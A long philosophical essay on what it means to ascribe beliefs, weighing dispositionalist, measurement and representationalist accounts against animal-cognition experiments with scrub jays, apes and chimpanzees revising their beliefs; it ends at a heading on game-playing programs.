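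Someone who thinks beliefs are dispositions can welcome this research. In *The Mind and the Brain*, his 1965 doctoral thesis, Dennett criticized strict behaviorists by imagining physicists who defined brittleness by which things break and when, and refused to consider crystal structure. But we can define brittleness this way and still study crystals. If we say a glass broke because it was brittle, we imply that a tougher glass would have survived the knock, and we leave it to physicists to find out what makes glass brittle. Similarly, if we say the dog is barking because it thinks the cat went up the oak, we rule out the explanation that it barks at this oak every afternoon. We leave it to biologists to find out how seeing the cat run toward the oak changed the dog's brain.

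A representationalist might then ask why we don't identify the belief with whatever the biologists find. One reason is that different inner states could produce the same dispositions, just as glass and dry biscuits are both brittle but have different structures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, who arrives in a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points, although we know almost nothing about what is in his head. Fodor could reply that Rudolfo couldn't behave so much like us without inner representations. Even if so, a dispositionalist can say the representations matter only because they give Rudolfo the right dispositions.

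This answers the charge of emptiness but raises a problem about causation. Most people would say that Rudolfo's belief about field goals *causes* him to cheer. If the belief is a disposition, the real cause may seem to be the inner state underlying it. A dispositionalist must either accept this or argue that dispositions can be causes too.

### The thermostat

In "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that we can ascribe three possible beliefs to an ordinary thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. On his account, the thermostat's goal is to keep the room all right, so it turns on the heating when it believes the room is too cold. He did not ascribe to it any beliefs about the weather or about its own beliefs. Many people find his conclusion absurd. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to talk this way to understand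 a thermostat, but he thought it was legitimate and that such a simple case would make it clearer what we are doing when we ascribe beliefs.

If predictive success is enough for belief, it is hard to say which things don't have beliefs. In *Dennett's Ark*, Johnson-Laird describes a paramecium, a single-celled organism that backs away when it bumps into an obstacle and swims off in a different direction. He remarks that it is natural to suppose the paramecium represents the world, realizes that something is in its way and decides on another course.

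Dennett can reply that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat gains us almost nothing. The rule "It turns on the heating below 18 degrees" is as short as any description of its beliefs and lets us predict as much. We have no such rule for the dog, which might bark, circle the tree, run to the maple if the cat jumps across, or give up and go home. Its behavior depends on where it thinks the cat is and how much it wants to catch it.

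This reply works less well with Dennett's 1971 definition, which makes something an intentional system only relative to the strategies of a person trying to predict it. Davidson's missile would be an intentional system for the puzzled observer but not for the engineers who built it, and a dog could stop being one because neuroscientists had learned more about its brain. Dennett's later view avoids this problem. A neuroscientist who predicted every movement of the dog from its brain might still miss the pattern shared by its different ways of getting at the cat, but the pattern would be there whether or not she noticed it.

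Dennett has to accept that the thermostat and the dog differ only in degree. A newly hatched duckling will follow the first moving thing it sees, even if this is not its mother. In 1971 Dennett pointed out that we then say the duckling "believes" the thing is its mother, but put the word in quotation marks because its behavior is so inflexible. Schwitzgebel can also exclude the thermostat, or nearly so, since it matches almost none of the profile of a person who thinks the room is too cold, such as shivering, looking for a sweater or wondering whether someone has left a window open.

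Another way to exclude the thermostat is to say that its states are about the temperature only because we use them that way. Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) discusses a similar case, a vending machine built to accept American quarters. Its owners can move it to Panama and use it to accept quarter-balboas, which it cannot distinguish from quarters. Accepting an American quarter then counts as a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. But we can say that the dog is wrong about the oak without anyone first deciding what the dog is for.

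Dennett would not use this argument to separate the dog from the thermostat, because he rejects the idea that minds have original meaning while machines have only borrowed meaning. He separates them by how complicated and flexible their behavior is. This makes his view vulnerable to a different sort of counterexample, such as Ned Block's imagined machine that looks up every reply in a conversation in an enormous stored table. Schwitzgebel has more room to deny that such a machine believes what it says, since he can ask whether it would also draw the right conclusions and feel surprised when it turned out to be wrong.

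## Whether the that-clause names something in the thinker

The dispute over whether the dog's belief is an inner state or a disposition is partly about what the that-clause implies about the dog. On the relational analysis, the that-clause names a proposition to which the report relates the dog. *Folk psychological realism without representational commitments* takes this analysis to imply that anyone who has a thought has its content present to the mind, which would make it doubtful that animals and small children have thoughts. But a sentence can relate a thing to an abstract object without implying that the object is present in the thing, as a report of temperature relates a thing to a number.

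### Measuring a belief

"The soup is at 40°C" relates the soup to the number 40, but the number isn't in the soup. We use it to specify which of many possible states the soup is in, and that state, rather than the number, melts the butter. In *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979), Paul Churchland suggested that we use propositions in the same way in belief reports. *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011) lists Hartry Field, Stalnaker, Dennett and Davidson among the others who drew this comparison at about that time, and Robert Matthews developed it at length in *The Measure of Mind* (2007). On this measurement account, "thinks that the cat is up the oak" describes a state of the dog, and we use the proposition to specify which state it is.

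In *The Semantic Reading of Propositionality and Its Relation to Cognitive-Representational Explanations*, Glauer (2015) explains how this could work, starting with length. To measure a rod, we count how many unit rods, laid end to end, match it. If two rods each get the number two, together they match a rod that gets the number four. This assignment of numbers is a homomorphism, which means it preserves certain relations. A longer rod gets a greater number, and joining rods corresponds to adding numbers, so we can use arithmetic on these numbers to learn about the rods' lengths, but not their color.

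For beliefs, we need a map m that assigns a proposition m(x) to each belief state x. It might preserve relations such as these:

- If being in state x tends to put the thinker into state y, then m(y) follows from m(x).
- If being in state x tends to drive out state y, then m(x) and m(y) conflict.

People sometimes reason badly, so the fit would be rough. But where it holds, we can work out what someone will come to think by asking what follows from what she already thinks. The propositions don't cause anything, just as the number 40 doesn't melt butter heated to 40°C. The account also leaves open what kind of state we are measuring. Matthews combines it with a dispositionalist view of the attitudes, according to his Rutgers profile, *Robert Matthews*.

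Some features of a measurement come from the scale. The Celsius temperature of soup at 40°C is twice that of soup at 20°C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 104 and 68, and 104 is only about one and a half times 68. The ratio depends on the scale because converting to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and then adding 32, and adding 32 changes the ratio. Ratios between temperature differences stay the same, because the 32 cancels out when we subtract. The step from 20°C to 40°C is twice the step from 10°C to 20°C, and in Fahrenheit these steps are 36 and 18 degrees. In general, if m is a good scale of this kind, so is am + b for any positive a and any b, and only what holds on all of these scales is a fact about the soup.

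Physicists can nevertheless say how many times hotter one thing is than another, because they discovered an absolute zero. In kelvins, which are counted from that zero, the hotter soup is only about 7 percent hotter. To give such ratios a meaning, physicists needed a discovery about heat, which they could not have made by studying the Celsius scale.

### What belongs to the words and what to the thinker

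The language of a that-clause is clearly part of the scale we use to describe a belief. Crane (1992) points out in *Numbers and Propositions* that we attribute the same belief to Fred whether we relate his belief that snow is white to an Italian sentence or a German one. Something similar is true of the abstract objects that philosophers use as propositions. Joseph Melia noticed that we could represent Fred's belief that a bears the relation R to b by the ordered triple ⟨a, R, b⟩ or by ⟨R, a, b⟩. Crane agrees that nothing about Fred makes either one the right choice.

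The number of beliefs someone has may also be a feature of the scale. *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* argues that we understand one another's minds holistically and without words, and divide this understanding into separate sentences to communicate it. If so, we shouldn't expect to find out whether the dog has one belief (that the cat is up the oak) or two (that the cat is up something, and that this thing is the oak).

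It is harder to say whether the concepts in a that-clause belong to the thinker. Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, imagines a man called Paul who thinks that some catlike animals are really giant salamanders, and that his neighbor owns one. Paul mutters, "There's that cat again; stalking crickets, no doubt!" His aunt Lydia overhears and concludes that he thinks a cat is stalking crickets. On the philosopher Brian Loar's view, her report is true, although her word "cat" doesn't capture how Paul thinks of the animal. Pitt objects that one belief would then have two contradictory contents, since a cat is a mammal and Paul thinks this animal is an amphibian. He considers reports like Lydia's good enough for practical purposes but not literally true. He thinks other that-clauses, especially those we use about ourselves, can capture exactly what a person thinks.

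Lydia's report is a good guide to where Paul will look, but not to what would surprise him. Lydia would expect him to be astonished if the animal laid eggs in a pond. So whether Paul takes the animal to be a mammal is a fact about him that doesn't depend on the language of the report. This suggests a test like the one for temperatures. If two that-clauses differ, but we would predict the same actions, inferences and surprises from both, we have no reason to think the difference corresponds to anything in the thinker.

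Crane thinks the comparison with physical quantities fails here. Even after we decide which abstract objects to use as numbers, we still have to choose a unit before we can weigh a bag of sugar. We have no such choice left once we decide which abstract objects to use as propositions. If we assign Fred a proposition that is true in different circumstances, we ascribe a different belief to him.

He is right about this difference, but it doesn't show that there is a proposition in Fred. Counting the eggs in a box involves no choice of unit either, so every correct count gives the same number, yet that number is not in the box.

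### Prior and Bach on what the report names

The logician Arthur Prior denied that a belief report names a proposition at all. Trueman (2017), in *The Prenective View of Propositional Content*, defends Prior's proposal by contrasting two ways of dividing up the same sentence:

[Simon] believes [that Sharon is funny]

[Simon] believes that [Sharon is funny]

In the first version, "believes" joins the names of two things, a man and a proposition. In the second, "believes that" joins a name to a sentence, and no part of the report names a proposition. The speaker uses the sentence "Sharon is funny" to express what Simon believes, without referring to it. This would explain where Frey went wrong, because on Prior's parsing the speaker needs the sentence to make the report, and the cat need not hold any sentence true.

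The usual objection concerns inferences. If Simon and Daniel both believe that Sharon is funny, it follows that there is something they both believe. Crawford (2014), in *Propositional or Non-Propositional Attitudes?*, describes how defenders of propositions rely on such inferences. They can write the conclusion in ordinary logic as

∃x (Simon believes x and Daniel believes x),

where x is a proposition. Prior has to write

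∃p (Simon believes that p and Daniel believes that p),

where p stands in the place of a sentence rather than a name. Quine thought this kind of quantification illegitimate. Trueman accepts it, and he raises a difficulty for the other side. The proposition that Sharon is funny is itself true or false, so it has a content too. If having a content means standing in a relation to a proposition, then this proposition must get its content by standing in a relation to itself, which explains nothing. So propositions must have their contents in some other way. It would then be simpler to say that beliefs have theirs in that way as well, with no proposition in between.

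Fodor could accept Prior's parsing and still say that Simon believes that Sharon is funny because a sentence in his head means that she is. But he could no longer argue that the report mentions an object which Simon must have in mind.

In "Do Belief Reports Report Beliefs?" (1997), Kent Bach questions whether the that-clause gives exactly what the person believes. He starts from an example of Saul Kripke's. Peter hears a recording by the pianist Paderewski and decides that he has musical talent. Later Peter hears about a politician called Paderewski, wrongly assumes that this is someone else, and decides that the politician has no musical talent. It seems true both that Peter believes that Paderewski has musical talent and that he believes that Paderewski has no musical talent, yet Peter has made no error of logic. Bach concludes that a that-clause only describes what someone believes. On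 his view, "Peter believes that Paderewski has musical talent" means roughly that Peter believes something that can be true only if Paderewski has musical talent. This doesn't tell us exactly what Peter believes, just as "Ann ate a fruit" doesn't tell us which fruit she ate.

Bach's view would explain how we can report a belief truly when we can't put all of it into words, as Beck thinks happens with animals. But the explanation works only if the belief is *more* specific than the that-clause. Suppose the dog thinks only that there is something to chase up the oak. That belief would be true if a squirrel were up there, so it doesn't require a cat, and on Bach's view the owner's report would be false.

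### Stalnaker's contents without parts

Stalnaker takes a proposition to be a set of possible situations, which, unlike a sentence, has no subject or predicate. "The cat is above the dog" and "the dog is below the cat" pick out the same set. If the contents of beliefs are sets of this kind, the dog at the oak only needs to be in a state that fits the situations in which the cat is up the oak and not those in which the cat is somewhere else. It doesn't need one symbol for the cat and another for the tree.

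*Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001), a Toronto dissertation, argues that contents of this sort make it far more plausible that animals have beliefs. They also help answer Davidson's question about the oldest tree in sight. In some possible situations, the cat is up the oak but an older tree stands next to it. If the dog's state also fits those situations, the dog thinks that the cat is up the oak but not that it is up the oldest tree in sight. This seems right, since the dog would presumably still bark at the oak if there were an older tree beside it. But the dissertation finds significant problems in possible-worlds theories and prefers a related theory by Jon Barwise and John Perry.

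In *Propositions as Objects of the Attitudes*, Buchanan and Grzankowski (2019) argue that a theory of mind needs propositions only to keep track of how mental states represent things. A set of possible worlds can serve this purpose, although the set itself represents nothing. To believe that snow is red is to represent the world as having the feature that all the worlds in the set share. They also point out that Carla may fear that Oscar snores without fearing any proposition, so the content of her fear is not what she is afraid of.

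For Buchanan and Grzankowski, the that-clause tells us how the thinker represents the world. But on Glauer's version of the measurement account, the state we measure need not have any propositional content of its own, and the proposition only marks that state's place among others. Hutto (2013), in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, holds a similar view about animals. He thinks their beliefs are directed at situations but do not represent them in a way that could be true or false. But the people at the window said "thinks" because the dog had got something wrong, which is hard to square with Hutto's view.

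### What the map is supposed to preserve

We can find out which of two rods is longer by holding them side by side, before we assign numbers to them. To measure beliefs, we would similarly need relations among belief states that we can recognize without using propositions, and nobody has supplied a satisfactory set. We can say that state x tends to produce state y, but we identify x as "the state of thinking that the cat is up the oak", which already uses a proposition. Glauer, who defends the measurement account, admits that someone still has to formalize both the psychological states and the propositions. Until then we learn little from the account, because "homomorphisms abound". He thinks we could find one even between propositions and the movements of the sun and stars.

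The relations of following from and conflicting with can settle little by themselves, as an example shows. Suppose the cat is in the oak, in the maple or at home, and we assign propositions to three possible states of the dog as follows.

| State | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| x | The cat is in the oak | The cat is at home |
| y | The cat is in a tree | The cat is not in the oak |
| z | The cat is not in the oak | The cat is in a tree |

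We get the second map from the first by swapping "in the oak" and "at home" throughout. On both maps, what we assign to x implies what we assign to y and conflicts with what we assign to z. So we cannot tell from these relations whether a dog in state x thinks that the cat is in the oak or thinks that it is at home. We prefer the first map because the dog got into state x by seeing the cat run toward the oak and is now barking there. The map must therefore also preserve connections with perception and action.

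We can observe some of these connections without using that-clauses. But whether the dog barks also depends on what it wants, so we have to measure beliefs and desires together. Frank Ramsey showed how to do this for a person in "Truth and Probability" (1926). If her choices among bets are consistent in certain ways, we can assign numbers to how strongly she believes things and how much she wants them. For her desires, we can choose the zero and the unit, as we do for temperature. This is measurement in the full sense. However, the experimenter has to describe the bets ("you win if the train is late") and assume that she understands them as he does. We can therefore use Ramsey's method to measure how strongly someone believes something only once we know what she believes or doubts.

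Glauer suspects that belief reports measure the structure of people's observable behavior, together with what they have seen and been told, rather than the structure of anything inside them. For example, he can tell that you know the earth is roughly a sphere without finding out when you learned it. This view makes the objection less serious, because we can observe people's behavior and circumstances independently. But it also brings the measurement account close to Dennett's real patterns. A report that measures a pattern of behavior gives us no reason by itself to think that one inner state produces the behavior.

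### Whether reasoning requires states with parts

A woman believes that if the car is in the drive, her husband is home. She sees the car and concludes that he is home. She can reason in the same way about almost any subject, including one she has just heard of. A natural explanation is that her belief about the car and her husband has parts, one of which matches the belief she forms when she sees the car. A single mechanism could then find the match and draw the conclusion, whatever the subject. If her belief states had no parts, she would need a separate connection for each inference, and a thousand simple beliefs can be combined in pairs to form 999,000 such conditionals.

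This is one of Fodor's main reasons for thinking that beliefs are inner sentences. Peter Carruthers extends the idea to insects. In a passage that Hutto quotes, Carruthers says that a honeybee's thought that nectar is 200 meters north of the hive really is composed of concepts of nectar, distance, direction and hive. *Troubles with the Received View* (2007), a chapter of *The Measure of Mind*, examines two general arguments for accounts like Fodor's. One is that they would explain the most noticeable features of beliefs, and the other is that cognitive science presupposes them and has been successful.

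A defender of the measurement account can agree that the woman's belief states have parts. The account implies only that we can't discover this from the grammar of "she thinks that he is home". Ratios of temperature became meaningful when physicists learned more about heat. Similarly, psychologists might learn enough about reasoning to justify attributing some of a that-clause's structure to the thinker's belief states, though only for thinkers who reason as the woman does.

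The objection is harder for Stalnaker to answer. If the woman's beliefs amount to a single set of possible worlds, then as soon as she believes both premises she has ruled out every world in which her husband is out, and she has nothing left to infer. Stalnaker replies that people keep their beliefs in separate compartments, and that to reason is to put them together. This explains how she could have both beliefs for a while without drawing the conclusion, but not how she puts them together, and the mechanism for combining them may well need states with parts.

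But those parts need not be like words. Someone who learns that the bank is north of the church, and that the school is north of the bank, can draw a map and see from it that the school is north of the church. The map has parts, but none of them is a predicate like Armstrong's R. Malcolm's dog does nothing at the oak that requires it to combine premises as the woman does, so its barking is no evidence that its belief has parts of either kind.

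## What experiments on animals can show

The people at the window saw Malcolm's dog bark at one tree on one afternoon. To tell whether an animal believes something or merely behaves in a way that fits the report, we also need to know what it would do if it had different information, wanted something else or were in a new situation. Experimenters can change these things one at a time.

### What kind of flexibility belief requires

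Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, but this doesn't show that they think the nestmates are dead. The smell of oleic acid triggers the carrying every time, so once we know that an ant has registered the smell, we can predict more or less exactly what it will do. Starzak and Newen point out in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* that a belief doesn't determine behaviour in this way. If Harry believes that the sun is shining, he may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer.

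An animal that can learn may still be more like the ant than like Harry. When a predator walks toward a piping plover's nest, the plover acts as if it had a broken wing, lures the predator away and then takes off. It can learn that a particular person who often comes close never attacks the nest, but this only changes what sets off the display. Once the plover has classified something near its nest as a predator, the display is its only response. Its inner state both registers the predator and directs the response. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls such states pushmi-pullyu representations. A belief, by contrast, is "decoupled", meaning that having the information does not yet commit the creature to any particular action.

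Starzak and Newen say that a creature has a belief if it has an informational state that meets three conditions.

1. The state is sufficiently decoupled from motivation, and the creature can combine it with other information and with different desires.
2. The state has some structure, usually with elements that represent objects, properties or substances.
3. The creature is sensitive to new information, groups together information about the same object or kind of situation, and adjusts the state in the light of new evidence.

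The flexibility that matters is therefore the ability to use learned information in *new* behavior. For example, rats in an eight-arm maze can learn that if there is ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning, there will be chocolate in arm 7 at midday. They can also learn to ignore some of the arms when the experimenter changes the task. Starzak and Newen think this justifies saying that the rat has a belief, because the rat combines information about food, place and time, and can quickly recombine it.

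Even within one animal, some states are more decoupled from particular responses than others. Vervet monkeys have a specific escape response for each of eagles, snakes and leopards, but they use what they know about one another's social relations in many ways. On this account, their states concerning social relations are more like beliefs than their states concerning predators are.

This gives Starzak and Newen an answer to Stich, who found it absurd to explain Fido's digging by a belief that nobody can state. They agree with him that we need a specific belief to explain a specific action. But the wider pattern of an animal's behavior can show that it has beliefs before we know what any of them are, and an approximate report of a belief is then often enough to explain what the animal does. Similarly, saying that a three-year-old thinks Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow explains why she is painting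 him a picture, even though she can't define "uncle".

Some realists think belief requires more than flexibility. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), a conference abstract, counts an animal as having beliefs only if at least some of its representations have a language-like structure and it forms, stores and updates them much as people do. It still concludes that a vast number of species probably have beliefs, and mentions tentative evidence of abstract representation in bees. It also suggests that there is no sharp line between species that have beliefs and species that don't, since an animal may have some of the required features without the others.

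### Scrub jays and old worms

Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson used this habit to test whether the birds remember what they hid, where and how long ago. Jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot and peanuts keep. Each bird hid one food in one side of a tray of sand and, 120 hours later, the other food in the other side. Four hours after that it could search both sides, so the worms had been buried for either 4 or 124 hours.

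The experimenters started with 23 hand-raised jays and left out six that did not store both foods. One group had learned that old worms are inedible. For a second group, the experimenters always replaced the old worms with fresh ones. Before each test they removed all the food and changed the sand, so that the birds could not see or smell where to dig. In the first group, four of the five birds looked first on the worm side after 4 hours, and all five looked first on the peanut side after 124 hours. Every bird in the second group looked first on the worm side both times.

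Association could explain how a bird remembers what is where. *Episodic memory in animals?* compares this to a rat learning to press the left lever for water and the right lever for food. So the argument depends on the birds' sensitivity to time. They might have noticed only which side of the tray seemed less familiar, but according to *Time in mind*, later experiments ruled this out by varying whether the birds hid the worms before or after the peanuts.

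Critics also suggested that the birds' memory of the worms had faded. A jay that can search usually does, so if it has forgotten where the worms are and has only two places to look, it may dig on the peanut side without remembering any peanuts. But birds in the second group went back to the worm side after the same delay, which is evidence against this explanation. Later evidence that jays learn when to return for food that ripens also counts against it, because a fading memory would not make a bird more likely to come back as time passes.

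In *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) tested the suggestion more directly by letting birds search four trays, including two in which they had never been able to hide anything. A jay that has merely forgotten should search all four. They report replicating the earlier findings, but only four of their eleven birds finished, and each was tested only once at each delay. With so few birds, their pairwise comparisons could not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, whatever the jays did.

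For a realist, the jays are good evidence that a bird stores information and decides later how to use it. When it hides the worms, it can't know how long it will be away. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* includes among its criteria for this kind of memory that the stored information doesn't specify its later use, which is close to what Starzak and Newen mean by decoupling. But the birds in these experiments used the information only to recover food, so their states are less decoupled than most human beliefs.

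Malcolm could agree that the jay thinks the worms have gone bad, and add that we are only relating its digging to the larger pattern of how jays store food. But two jays facing the same tray may dig on different sides because of what they learned weeks ago. The two dogs at the oak raise the same problem, though the gap between what the animals saw and what they do is much longer for the jays. Davidson would call all of this behavior learning and discrimination, since a jay can avoid old worms without thinking that it might be mistaken about them.

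A dispositionalist will ask which belief the bird's dispositions match. For a third group, the experimenters took the worms away during the long delay, as a thief would, and the birds showed no significant preference for either side after 124 hours. So a jay that thinks its worms have rotted and one that thinks they have gone would both have reason to look elsewhere. We would need other tests to choose between the two reports, such as whether the bird still chases rivals away from the spot.

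### Apes and the empty cup

In 2004 the psychologist Josep Call tested 30 apes of four species with two cups, one of which held food. On some trials he showed them only the empty cup, or shook only the empty cup, which made no sound. As a group, the apes then tended to choose the other cup, although they had neither seen nor heard food in it. It looks as if they reasoned by what logicians call a disjunctive syllogism: the food is in one cup or the other, it is not in this one, so it is in that one.

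But an ape choosing between two cups could choose correctly just by avoiding the one it knows is empty, without concluding anything about what is in the other. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, therefore measured how confident chimpanzees were in their choices. After a chimpanzee had chosen one of two cups, they offered it a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted this offer more often when they couldn't see where the food went. When they received information about the cup they hadn't chosen, they adjusted their choices accordingly. Avoiding empty cups doesn't explain why a chimpanzee would accept a smaller reward in place of the cup it had already chosen.

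Jones and Call conclude that a creature can solve a disjunctive syllogism without language, but their chimpanzees may not have used anything with the form of a syllogism. A chimpanzee might expect food in each cup to some degree, and expect it more strongly in one when it learns that the other is empty. It would then make the same choices without any inner symbol for "or" or "not". The results show that what a chimpanzee learns about one cup affects what it expects of another, but they don't settle whether apes think in Fodor's inner sentences.

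Individual apes also differ. In *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools*, three chimpanzees could use a tool to inspect containers before choosing one. If they had already seen that four were empty, they could work out where the food was without the tool. Only Sherman used it less in that case than when he had seen just one empty container. The chimpanzees' choices alone would not have revealed this difference, because after using the tool Lana chose correctly on all 24 of her trials and Sherman on 14 of 15.

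Apes also miss some inferences that seem easy to us. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes chimpanzees that had learned to stand blocks upright for food. When they got a block that looked normal but would not stand, they did not inspect it to find out why, unlike children in a similar task. A dispositionalist can accept both results. A chimpanzee that expects food in the second cup is ready to draw some of the conclusions a person would draw, but perhaps not many.

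The title of Jones and Call's paper directly challenges Davidson, who thinks that a creature without language cannot recognize that it could be wrong. He could reply that a chimpanzee that trades its cup for a guaranteed reward is only less confident, which doesn't require thinking about its own beliefs. The paper challenges Malcolm less, since he would let us say that the chimpanzee thinks the food is in the other cup but would deny that it went through the premises.

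### Where a mistaken person will look

Other experiments bear on Davidson's claim that a believer must have the concept of belief. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans while tracking their eyes. In one film, a man watches an actor in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The man goes indoors, the actor runs away, and the man comes back to look for him. Before the man reached either haystack, most of the apes that looked at one looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect to find the actor. The actor had left, so the apes were not simply looking where they themselves expected him to be. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, such results suggest that chimpanzees understand false beliefs, "at least on an implicit level".

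The apes may instead have relied on a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. In 2019 Kano and colleagues tried to rule this out with a barrier. Some apes first learned from experience that the barrier was opaque, while others learned that one that looked the same could be seen through from close up. All the apes then watched a film in which someone moved an object while a man stood behind such a barrier. Only the apes whose barrier had been opaque tended to expect the man to search in the wrong place. Both groups saw the same film, so the apes must have used what they had learned about seeing through the barrier.

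But looking times and first looks are delicate measures. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues reported that they could not reliably reproduce the results of several similar tests with people. Chimpanzees also keep track of what others have seen when they choose food, which can be tested without measuring looks. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a game with three buckets, two of which held food. A chimpanzee and its competitor both saw one piece being hidden, but only the chimpanzee saw the other. When the competitor had already chosen, out of the chimpanzee's sight, the chimpanzee avoided the piece they had both seen, which was probably gone. When the chimpanzee chose first, it had no reason to avoid either piece. This suggests that chimpanzees do not simply avoid any food a rival has seen. But they could succeed by tracking what the competitor had seen, without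 ascribing a *false* belief to it.

These results matter most for Davidson's argument. If an ape understands that someone has a false belief, it has the concept of belief without having a language. Davidson could reply that the apes track what others have seen and where they will go, but have no concept of truth or falsity. The barrier test doesn't refute this reply, but it makes it seem less likely that the apes rely only on rules about how people move.

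*The Lower Bounds of Belief* argues that even if these results don't show that apes ascribe beliefs, they are excellent evidence that apes *have* beliefs, for example about what another animal will do. A realist might add that the ape must distinguish where the actor went from where the man will look for him. But an ape could expect the man to go to the haystack and do nothing with this expectation except glance there. By Starzak and Newen's standard, and a dispositionalist's, the bucket game is better evidence of belief, because the chimpanzee used what it knew about its rival to get food. Malcolm can accept all these results, since on his view the dog at the oak thinks that the cat is up there whether or not the dog understands anyone's mistakes.

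### Chimpanzees that lose their evidence

A person may give up a belief because she gets better evidence for an alternative, or because she discovers that her original evidence was no good. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda change their minds for such reasons. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference talk abstract, gives samples and statistics for experiments of this design.

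In the first two experiments, 15 chimpanzees chose between two places where food might be. They received evidence for one place and chose, then received evidence for the other and chose again. They switched significantly more often when the first evidence was the weaker (χ² = 14.03 in one experiment and 20.52 in the other, p < .001 in both). But a chimpanzee could do this by following whichever clue impressed it more, without thinking about why it had made its first choice.

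The next experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, makes this explanation less plausible. A chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and chose that box. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a fully transparent screen. The stone and the picture undermine the original evidence but are not direct evidence that the food is in the other location. The chimpanzees switched to the other location significantly more often after seeing the stone or the picture than after seeing the leaf or the transparent screen (χ² = 16.27, p < .001), and the effect did not differ significantly between the visual and auditory versions.

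The chimpanzees seem to have connected the stone with the noise, since the leaf shows that they were not simply put off by finding something inedible in the box. Hanna Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that their behavior is evidence of being "really aware why you hold certain beliefs". Her colleague Jan Engelmann similarly says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behavior is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection.

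A less demanding explanation is that the chimpanzee thinks only about the box. It may think that the stone made the noise, so there is no longer any reason to expect an apple there. This requires some grasp of what causes what, but the chimpanzee need not think about its own belief or its reason for holding it. People can reason in the same way. When a noise in the attic turns out to be a loose shutter, we may stop expecting a burglar without ever thinking "my evidence for a burglar has gone".

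*Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* offers some support for the richer explanation. When new evidence conflicted with equally strong old evidence, apes looked for more information, and they first checked the place that matched their earlier belief. This suggests that they did not just replace one piece of evidence with the next. But an animal that expected food in both places and could inspect only one at a time might do the same.

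The 2026 abstract also describes a social experiment with 22 chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee chose a location with or without evidence, and a competitor then chose the other location, also with or without evidence. The chimpanzee could tell whether its competitor had seen any evidence, even when it could not see that evidence itself. It changed its choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only the chimpanzee did. This result is striking if it holds up, but it is statistically much weaker than the other results (z = 2.02, p = .043).

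This fits Starzak and Newen's third condition very well. A dispositionalist can also count it as strong evidence of belief, since a readiness to give up a belief when the evidence for it fails is central to how we expect believers to behave. A realist has to explain how the chimpanzee linked the stone, the noise and the expected apple, and it is hard to see how the animal could have done so without inner states that carry information about all three.

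Malcolm can still say that the chimpanzee thought there was an apple in the box and then stopped thinking so. But his later claim that an animal's belief is just its behavior in the circumstances becomes harder to defend. Before the experimenter takes anything out, chimpanzees in both conditions have heard a rattle and chosen the same box. They behave differently afterwards because the stone is relevant to what they expected to find.

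Davidson would ask whether the chimpanzee was surprised in his sense, aware that what it had believed was false. If Schleihauf and Engelmann are right, the chimpanzee has at least some of the reflection that he thought only speakers could have. If it thought only about the box, Davidson can treat its change of choice as he treats the dog's. Both explanations predict that the chimpanzee will switch boxes, so the switch does not show which is correct.

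### Whether any experiment could show that an animal entertained a proposition

None of these experiments tests whether an animal entertained a proposition. The researchers recorded where animals dug, looked or reached. A woman who took the test with the stone without speaking would point to the other box whether she was saying to herself "it was only a stone" or thinking about something else.

Researchers who study memory in animals can't ask them what they experience, as they could ask a person. People who recall an event often report a conscious experience of going back to it. *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* explains that nobody can test for this experience in animals, because there are no agreed behavioral signs of consciousness. Clayton and Dickinson therefore used the term "episodic-*like*" memory, and tested only whether jays could use information about what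 happened, where and when.

We could treat entertaining a proposition in the same way and ask what a creature can do when it has a possibility in mind but hasn't yet accepted it. It might prepare for the possibility, look for signs of it, or work out what to do if it were true. Jones and Call's chimpanzees come closest to this, because they seem to have treated their first guess as open to doubt. A better experiment would have to distinguish an animal that considers a possibility from one that half expects it. For example, an ape might learn something about a place where it does not expect food, and show that it has already worked out what it would need if food were there.

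Such an experiment could give evidence that the animal uses an inner representation of a possibility, which would satisfy Fodor if that is all "entertaining" means. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study of belief revision, leaves open how apes could represent the propositions that make up human beliefs, and Scientific American adds that they may think mainly in pictures. An ape that pictured an apple in a box would have a possibility in mind without anything like a sentence.

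If "entertaining" means having the proposition consciously in mind, we would need a sign of conscious thought that doesn't depend on speech. Neuroscientists might find brain activity that occurs when people report a passing thought and not when they act without one, and then look for it in apes. But the activity might come from preparing to report a thought rather than from having it, and we couldn't find out which by experimenting on apes. On Malcolm's view, no result could show that an ape had an unspoken thought, because an ape could never tell us about it later. Someone who rejects this view can treat the brain activity as some evidence that apes have such thoughts, but how strong it is depends on what we can establish about people, who can tell us what they were thinking.

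## Beliefs ascribed to chess programs and game-playing networks

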